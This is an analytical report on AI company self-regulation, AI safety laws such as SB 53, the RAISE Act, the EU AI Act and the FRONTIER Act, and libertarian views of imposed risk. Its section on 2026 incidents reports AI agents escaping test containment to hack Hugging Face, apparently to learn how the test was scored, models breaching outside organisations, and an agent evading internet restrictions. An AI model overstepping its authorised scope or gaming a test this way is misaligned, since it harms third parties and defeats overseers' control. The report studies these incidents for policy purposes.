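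|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now | Make a strong case that individuals and small groups are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on specific threats | Make the same case for well-funded groups |
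| Automate AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects and keep logs of all critical development work | Make the same case for states, malicious employees and the models themselves |

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. The company must get an outside review only if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information, although the trust can ask for one at any time.

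Anthropic can also change the thresholds in its policy. One was once defined as a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 the company changed this to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July the test was whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or had probably helped to double the pace of progress. There may be good reasons for each change, since nobody had tried to define these dangers before, but a company that can change its own thresholds will rarely be found to have crossed them.

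Even a fixed threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. The company says it has applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, which it first did in May 2025.

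### The pledge to pause

Besides promising safeguards, Anthropic's original policy said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026.

Its main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, and that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments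 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund give another reason. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or stop work. High pollution fines can discourage honest reporting in the same way.

Anthropic now promises to delay a model that crosses the AI research threshold only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. In the race model, a developer that works safely against a careless rival gets nothing, so we would expect a company to keep roughly this kind of promise, which applies mainly when it would lose little by waiting.

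Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. One wrote in the forum debate on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now considered all such commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were less troubled, because a footnote in the old policy had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They had doubted the company would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow.

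In place of the pledge, Anthropic began publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one of those goals in October 2026, nearly three months early. This is encouraging, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

In early 2025, Google also withdrew its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Competition was part of the reason, according to Wildeford in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. He still considers voluntary promises useful because they let companies find out which precautions are workable before governments require them, as some governments now require safety frameworks. If enough companies adopt a precaution, a court may also treat it as the standard of reasonable care, which would make it harder for a careless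 developer to defend a negligence claim.

### The incidents of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to its technical report on the incident. They had been taking part in a cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them isolated.

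METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described the breaches as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this explanation, according to a critic's list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

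Both companies were testing their models, as they had promised in 2023, and the tests themselves caused the harm. A rule that requires companies to test a model before release is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies how securely they must contain the model during the test.

Hugging Face told the public about the July attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The organisations in Anthropic's case waited as long as three months, and possibly longer, for a public account.

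### Pauses and delays

OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks and delaying its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The clearest case of a company's own test stopping a product was reported a few days later. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

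On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Ball (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that the Hugging Face attack had helped to change his mind. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

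Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that Amodei announced a delay in November. Anthropic would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November and move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. He put America's lead over Chinese developers at six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it.

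Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders saw neither the original date nor the work supposedly being done during the delay. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it was delaying training by more than a month, so part of the November announcement was old news. But the post concedes that the delay is probably real, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. This piece of self-regulation is therefore more believable than most, partly because of securities law.

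### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. This one-page voluntary agreement asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Monitoring of its models during training and use, with controls to stop them from getting into other computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
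3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. For now there is no common auditor or fixed testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

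Officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that date.

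These deadlines are an improvement on the 2023 commitments because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditor may not be effective. When factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors missed most of the illegal pollution. Anthropic's own policy is stricter about who can serve as a reviewer. It excludes people with a financial interest in the company and advises against those whose income depends entirely on AI developers. The other signatories could easily adopt the same rule, but each company would still choose its own reviewer.

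### Restraint before and after incidents

If self-regulation works, companies should sometimes hold back before anything has gone wrong in public. They have done so, but not often.

| Action | Had there been a recent public incident? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic applies stricter weapons safeguards, May 2025 | No |
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model, February to June 2026 | No |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Yes |
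| Anthropic pauses riskier training, August 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training more widely, September 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, but internal tests gave the reason |
| Anthropic delays its next training run, autumn 2026 | Yes, but Amodei says it was not the reason |

Five of these seven actions came within about five months of the Hugging Face attack. This fits the view that self-regulation works mainly after public incidents. But AI models also became more capable during 2026, so the companies might have been reacting to the danger rather than the publicity. The table leaves out any model that a company quietly decided not to build, and any reckless decision that happened to do no harm.

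If companies do need an incident to make them careful, the public is relying on small disasters to come before large ones, since nobody would be left to write safety laws after a disaster that killed everyone. As an example of a disaster that led to regulation, Wildeford cites the 1911 collapse of a Pennsylvania dam, which killed 78 people and prompted the state's first dam safety law.

Outsiders could more easily check whether companies keep to their rules if each company gave an independent evaluator its planned training and release dates in advance, because other people could then confirm any delay. The evaluator could also repeat a random selection of the company's safety tests and publish any differences in the results. If evaluators seldom found a serious problem that the company had not already reported, this would be good evidence that self-regulation was working.

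We need to know whether the same failures keep happening to tell whether companies learn from incidents or merely apologise for them. The evidence so far is mixed. Less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run, its agents evaded their restrictions again, but this time the company stopped the run and reported the problem within about five days.

The hardest test of whether a company keeps to its own safety rules would come in a quiet year, if it found a problem that nobody outside knew about while a rival was about to release a better model. None of the pauses since July 2026 happened under those conditions.

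## How do AI laws divide the work between government and companies?

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its own model can keep quiet about it unless a law requires it to report the flaw, as several laws now do. Most of these laws let the developer write its own safety plan, but require it to publish the plan, follow it and report serious incidents. They differ more on who checks the developer's work and whether a government can stop a release.

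### The laws in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident to the state, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, but it does not require an outside audit.

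New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The legislature's first version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either state's law by requiring large developers to have an outside audit every year.

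The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In 2025, independent experts drafted a code of practice for the European Commission that describes how developers can meet these requirements. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, fine developers, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

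The table includes the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill in the United States, as its sponsors introduced it in July 2026.

| | Who writes the standard? | Who checks? | Largest penalty | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | The developer, which reports to the state | $1 million per violation | No specific power |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | The developer, with a state office overseeing it | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No specific power |
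| EU AI Act | The EU in outline; experts in the code of practice | The developer and the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer, above a federal minimum | Auditors and licensed verifiers that the developer hires | $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million a day for defying a stop order | Yes, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |

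The penalties differ enough to affect whether they deter violations. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model a month earlier than its framework allows. A single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if regulators were certain to find out. The federal bill counts each day as a separate violation, so fines for the month might reach $30 million, which is still too little. The EU could fine the developer $600 million, which would deter it if the chance of detection were above one in six.

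The EU has had trouble with another part of its law, which covers "high-risk" uses such as AI that screens job applicants. Companies can show they comply by following official technical standards, but the two private bodies writing those standards missed their 2025 deadline. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Delegating the standards brought in people who know the technology, but it also meant this part of the law could not start on time without the finished standards.

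### Licensing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a different division of the work, which they call regulatory markets. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve it. Every AI developer must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete for customers, which gives them a reason to find cheaper and better ways of checking. The government has the simpler job of watching the regulators and can take away the licence of any that fails.

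Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, similarly argues that technology changes too quickly for fixed rules. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

Developers may shop for a lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into bonds paid agencies to rate the bonds, and could go to another agency if they expected a bad grade. Hadfield and Clark accept that their scheme depends on the government preventing developers from shopping around this way.

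Letting developers shop for a regulator can defeat the scheme even if every private regulator is honest. Suppose there are five regulators, and each has an 80 per cent chance of recognising that a particular developer is dangerous. If the government assigns one at random, the developer has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If the developer can privately consult all five before choosing one, it has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one that would pass it, assuming the regulators make mistakes independently.

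California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers good reason to have their AI models certified, but also more reason to choose the least demanding certifier. In the bill's original form, the attorney general would license private bodies to certify models, and a certificate would give the developer a defence if someone sued it for an injury. Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors register with the state and that the public have a way to report their misconduct.

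### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the bill that comes closest to a national regulatory market. It would require two kinds of outside check.

1. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, must hire an auditor every year to see whether it follows its own safety framework.
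2. A developer that has spent at least $10 billion, and earned more than $5 billion, must also hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier reports at least every six months.

The second check is more valuable, because a company can follow a bad plan perfectly, but it would take longer to start. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the date it licensed the first verifier able to take on a client.

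One way to judge the arrangement is to compare it with the audit experiment in Gujarat, where auditors became much more honest after researchers changed four things at once. The bill includes only some of those changes.

| The Gujarat reform | The FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned each auditor at random | The developer chooses its verifier |
| A central fund paid a fixed fee | The developer pays |
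| Engineers repeated 20% of the readings | Officials may order a repeat assessment but do not have to |
| Accurate auditors earned more | A verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified proves unsafe |

The rule in the last row is well designed. A verifier can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then ignored, so it has a reason to report problems in writing. It must also send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress a draft. But losing a licence is a weak threat if the problem stays hidden until a catastrophe. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, though this may matter less than it seems because a verifier could never pay for the damage anyway.

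Congress could deal with much of the shopping problem by letting the department assign verifiers and set their fees. Developers would probably object to showing their secrets to a firm they had not chosen, but they would have to show them to some verifier either way.

### What counts as safe enough?

The verifier must judge whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as taking enough precautions that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could, in one of several listed ways, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

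The firm in the reference case would pass this test, because its activity is worth twice the expected harm. It would pass even without the $100 million precaution, which would do society five times as much good as it costs. The verifier is supposed to recommend the changes necessary to reach an acceptable level, which the firm has already reached. A better test would be whether any further precaution is worth its cost.

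The result also depends on the verifier's estimate of the risk. The same firm would fail badly if the verifier put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

The bill does not make clear what happens to a developer that fails and does nothing to correct the problem. The developer must tell the verifier within 14 days what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier must say whether that is adequate. The bill lists fines for withholding information and for missing reports, but none specifically for rejecting the verifier's advice. Future department rules might make some corrections compulsory. Otherwise, the government's main remedy would be an order to stop.

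### A stop order or a licence?

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the department would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

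A stop order puts the burden of proof on the government, so a model stays in use while officials gather evidence. Requiring approval before release, as for drugs, puts the burden on the company. The Trump administration considered requiring approval in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks. National Law Review reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. But the order President Trump signed about a month later made federal reviews voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House Accord in September was also voluntary.

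The choice between requiring approval before release and ordering a stop afterward depends partly on whether the company can withdraw the model. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off when someone discovers a problem. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so a stop order would come too late. Approval before release is therefore more useful for models with published weights.

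Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its stop orders and verifiers cover models used only internally. It would also make developers report critical safety incidents, including the loss of control over a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. But OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its own agents, so a report that met this deadline could still have arrived twelve days after the attack began.

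Other members of Congress want stronger powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys their proposals:

- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the testing of models.
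- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.

Superintelligence would be difficult to distinguish from existing models under the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, breaking into secure systems and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut it down, and existing models have already done the first two.

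Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but they cannot easily pass a law that the president opposes. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. President Trump has resisted anything he thinks could hold the industry back, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), though he has accepted voluntary audits.

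### One national rule or fifty state rules?

The fiercest argument over the federal bill has been about whether it should override state laws on the same subject, known as pre-emption. Technology companies want a single national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge such laws in court.

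The White House has also pressured states directly. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican bill on frontier AI was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It had passed a state House committee without opposition but died in the Senate.

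Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, had asked Congress to remove the pre-emption provision. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it pre-empted state laws.

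The July version narrowed pre-emption to outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks, but it dropped the three-year limit, so states would have lost those powers indefinitely. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed a federal "floor" that would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

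*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes two reasonable arguments from a debate in December. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, said that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to learn from. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he added. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses and might make some of them leave a state.

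Some inconsistent rules are harder to follow than others. If California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. But Schruers gave an example from online safety where following the stricter rule doesn't work, because companies must verify users' ages while facing limits on keeping the personal information needed to do so. Congress could set a minimum standard and override state laws only where a company cannot obey both. Someone would still have to decide whether a state law that was stricter in one way and looser in another was more protective overall.

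Without federal pre-emption, a single large state can in effect set the national standard, because developers are unlikely to train a separate model for California. This is a fair objection to leaving catastrophic risks to the states, since people in other states have no vote in California. The objection is weaker while Congress has no law of its own, because someone in Ohio is better off with California's protection than with none.

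### Small firms and missing products

The trade association that Schruers leads estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that, or roughly 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue that its economist expects if companies adopt AI faster. That revenue estimate depends on assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the association made those assumptions itself.

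The frontier safety laws largely exempt small companies. A start-up that builds an app on another developer's model would have few duties under the FRONTIER Act. The smallest developer required to have a yearly audit would be spending about $333 million a year on AI. If audits and reports cost it $5 million a year, that would be 1.5 per cent of its AI spending. For the smallest developer that also needed a licensed verifier, the same cost would be 0.15 per cent. Broader state laws, such as those on AI in hiring, apply to many more firms, so Schruers's concern is better founded there.

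Exemptions by size create a different problem, because a small company may build a dangerous model. If training methods kept improving at the rate estimated earlier, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in four years, far below the American threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it. They should be able to do both, or to cover a model based on its capabilities even if it took little computing power to train.

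Europeans have sometimes had to wait for AI products. In 2024 Apple held back its AI features from iPhones in the EU, blaming a competition law, and released them there the following spring. Meta said the same year that it would not offer Europeans an AI model that could handle images, citing uncertainty about regulation. Meta's main dispute with European regulators was over privacy and the use of people's posts for training. These delays are a drawback of regulation, but they are poor evidence against safety rules, since neither company was objecting to a safety test.

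The delays may also have been partly a bargaining tactic, because a company that wants looser rules gains from showing voters what they are missing. But the company loses sales while it waits, so bargaining alone is unlikely to make it withhold a popular product for long.

### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

The most common argument American politicians hear against safety rules is that China will overtake the United States. Vice President JD Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The rules might make everyone less safe if they led to a less careful country building the most powerful systems.

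Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that this argument holds only if going faster produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down substantially, and the lead does more for national security than the rules would have done. He thinks all three are false.

On the first, he points out that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. A lead that disappears so quickly is not worth much sacrifice. But the figure can also support the other side, since delay is riskier for a country with a small lead. A percentage on a performance test is hard to translate into months. In late 2026, Dario Amodei estimated that America was still six to twelve months ahead.

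The second point depends on the rule. Publishing a framework or admitting a verifier need not delay a release. If the government instead held every new model for a three-month review, and the developer could work on its next model in the meantime, its lead would shrink by three months once, not with every release. A rule that slowed all research by 10 per cent would reduce the lead by only about 1.2 months in the first year, but the losses would accumulate, and a six-month lead would be gone in five years.

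Abiri also argues that clear rules can help companies innovate, and he credits environmental standards with creating the car makers Tesla and BYD. That seems too strong, since both companies also needed much better batteries and had a good deal of government support. The research he cites finds only that environmental rules usually have little effect on competitiveness. That is encouraging, but those industries were not in a race where a few months might matter.

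Abiri's third point is the most persuasive. A leading country gains little from an advanced model if thieves can copy it or the developer loses control of it. Rules that protect model weights from theft would help preserve America's lead, as would controls on chip exports. Abiri also argues that without safeguards, hostile groups could more easily get help with biological weapons, which could kill Americans no matter which country built the model.

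Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, although officials are concerned largely with political content.

The rival-country argument is strongest against a strict rule that only one country adopts, such as a long ban on training. As in the race between two companies, each country may cut corners because it expects the other to, even if both would prefer to be careful. A country that could check what its rival was doing would have less reason to assume that it was cutting corners. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, plans a bill that would let American laboratories work with Chinese ones on shared tests and verification methods. This work could make a later agreement possible without requiring American developers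 to slow down in the meantime.

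## How do libertarians treat a catastrophe imposed on others?

A law that lets officials stop a dangerous AI model is justified only if a government may use force against a company that has not yet hurt anyone. Many libertarians deny that it may. They hold that people own themselves and whatever they have justly acquired, and that force is legitimate only to protect people and property against force, theft and fraud. On this view, the government may stop a burglar but may not ban motorcycling. A firm that might kill a million strangers is a harder case, because it has not attacked them but is putting them at risk.

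*Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982), an article in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, examines when one person has imposed a risk on another and when the other has accepted it. The passengers on Titan accepted at least part of their risk, while people who live near a reactor or a germ laboratory usually have not.

Imposed risks create a dilemma for libertarians. If any risk a person has not agreed to violates their rights, nobody may fly over a village or drive past a pedestrian without permission. If risk alone violates nobody's rights, nobody may stop the firm in the reference case until the catastrophe begins, when it is probably too late. Pollution lawsuits raise a similar problem. In *The Common Law Approach to Pollution Prevention*, Babcock, Brubaker and colleagues (2010) considered whether relying on such lawsuits would lead courts to shut down industry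 or would leave pollution almost unchecked because suing is expensive.

### Rothbard: no force before an overt act

Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted private courts and protection companies to replace the state, took the permissive side. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he argued that the law should forbid only physical invasions of a person or their property, and that people may defend themselves by force only once somebody has begun an "overt act" of aggression. On this view, Smith is the aggressor if he shoots Jones for frowning at him from across the street, however sincere his fear, but he may shoot first if Jones points a gun at him. Rothbard quotes the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who wrote that the act must be more than "risky".

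Rothbard's rule is severe once harm has happened, because people must pay for any they cause, even if they were careful. In an 1896 case, a shopkeeper facing a riot mistakenly shot a plainclothes policeman who had come to help him. Rothbard thought the shopkeeper should pay, although a reasonable person might have made the same mistake.

He gives two main reasons for waiting for an overt act before using force. One is that stopping a risk creates another, because people who have done nothing wrong are in more danger if others may use force against anything that alarms them. This is a serious point, since in 9,999 years out of 10,000, guards who seized the reference firm's plant would have prevented nothing.

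Rothbard's other reason is that risk is subjective, so nobody can measure it, compare it between people or add it up. He would regard the $1 billion of expected harm in the reference case as meaningless. This reason is harder to accept, because he approves of insurance, and an insurer that could not add up its customers' risks could not set a premium. He might reply that a premium is only a price that two parties agree on, but an insurer that miscalculates those risks can still go bankrupt.

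Under Rothbard's rules, nobody could inspect the reference firm or require it to hold a licence. He rejects building codes because he thinks they burden builders whose buildings have not fallen down. After a catastrophe the victims' heirs could sue, but some of his other rules would make it hard for them to recover much.

| Rothbard's rule | Effect in the reference case |
|---|---|
| The person suing must prove the cause beyond reasonable doubt, and statistics are not enough | If the deaths came from a disease, heirs would have to prove that it came from this plant |
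| Only the people who did or ordered the act are liable, not their employer | Heirs could sue a technician, but could not reach the firm's $20 billion |
| Only victims, their heirs or people who hold their claims may sue | A family that died together might leave nobody to bring a case |

Rothbard knew that many pollution victims would lose under these rules. If they could not prove who had harmed them, he wrote, "we must assent uncomplainingly". If a disaster killed everyone, there would be no heirs, defendants or courts, so the liability he relies on would never apply.

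The neighbours may therefore act only between the start of the overt act and the end of the disaster. Barnett first said that the overt act must involve an intention to commit a crime, but later withdrew this, so an accident could count. The neighbours may act once poison gas starts drifting over the firm's fence, but they might never get the chance to act against a germ that spreads before anyone notices it.

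Rothbard condemned nuclear weapons in a 1963 essay because nobody can aim them only at the guilty. Walter Block, one of his followers, similarly objects to private nuclear weapons but not to nuclear power. This distinction does not settle the case of the reference firm, which has a peaceful purpose but may kill a million people.

### Nozick: cross the boundary and pay

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) recognised that banning every risky action would "ill fit a picture of a free society". He therefore allowed people to cross the boundary of someone's rights without permission in some cases, provided they pay enough compensation to leave the victim no worse off in the victim's own opinion. This rule suits accidents, because nobody can ask a victim's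 permission before knowing who the victim will be.

Nozick would still forbid some acts even if the person who did them could compensate the victims, because of the fear such acts cause. Suppose a man announces that he may break your arm next month and will give you $2,000 if he does. You would probably spend the month afraid. So would others he threatened but never attacked, and nobody would compensate them for their fear. You would be much calmer if he said he might take your car on the same terms.

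Fear is a weak reason to stop the reference firm. If everyone in the world is equally exposed, each person's chance of dying in the catastrophe is 1 in 80 million a year, and Nozick notes that a low probability may make fear disappear. Fear also depends on what people know, so a plant kept secret would not cause any.

His point about compensation is much stronger. If nobody can compensate for an injury, his rule in effect forbids the act that causes it. He also asks how people can know that they will be able to afford the compensation they owe. The reference firm could pay only $20,000 for each death, and the people killed could not receive it.

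Nozick considered letting people sell their claims to compensation in advance, so that they could enjoy the money while they were alive. But the sale would not adequately compensate them for the risk the firm imposes. A 1 in 80 million chance of $20,000 is worth about a fortieth of a cent. If a death is valued at $10 million, as in the reference case, the same chance of death is valued at 12.5 cents, or 500 times as much.

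He also considered a threshold, under which a risk violates a person's rights once the expected harm to them reaches a fixed amount. He rejected this because, in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the threshold could not be higher than a penny. The reference firm's 12.5 cents exceeds that. But if people living under a flight path have a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of being killed by a falling aircraft, their expected harm is 10 cents, so a one-cent threshold would prohibit the flights too. An 11-cent threshold would stop the firm and permit the flights, but it would also mean that stealing 10 cents does not violate the owner's rights.

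Nozick thinks that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to those harmed by the ban. If they stop a man with epilepsy from driving, for example, they may have to help pay his taxi fares. Nozick meant this for ordinary activities that are very important in people's lives, so the reference firm would probably get nothing.

### Can libertarians weaken the right?

Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that the natural rights described by the philosopher John Locke would severely restrict pollution, because smoke crosses other people's boundaries. This differs from the light regulation people usually associate with strong property rights. The same rights may be too lax about risks that never turn into damage, since a firm that puts a city at risk for thirty years without an accident has damaged nobody's property.

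Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagines a pollutant from cars, aircraft and lawnmowers whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. If people's rights over their bodies are equally strong however small the harm, making somebody itch is as hard to justify as taking their spare kidney. Most industry would have to stop. Compensation would not solve this, because somebody like Howard Hughes, the billionaire who was terrified of contamination, might refuse any payment and so prevent everyone else from using lawnmowers.

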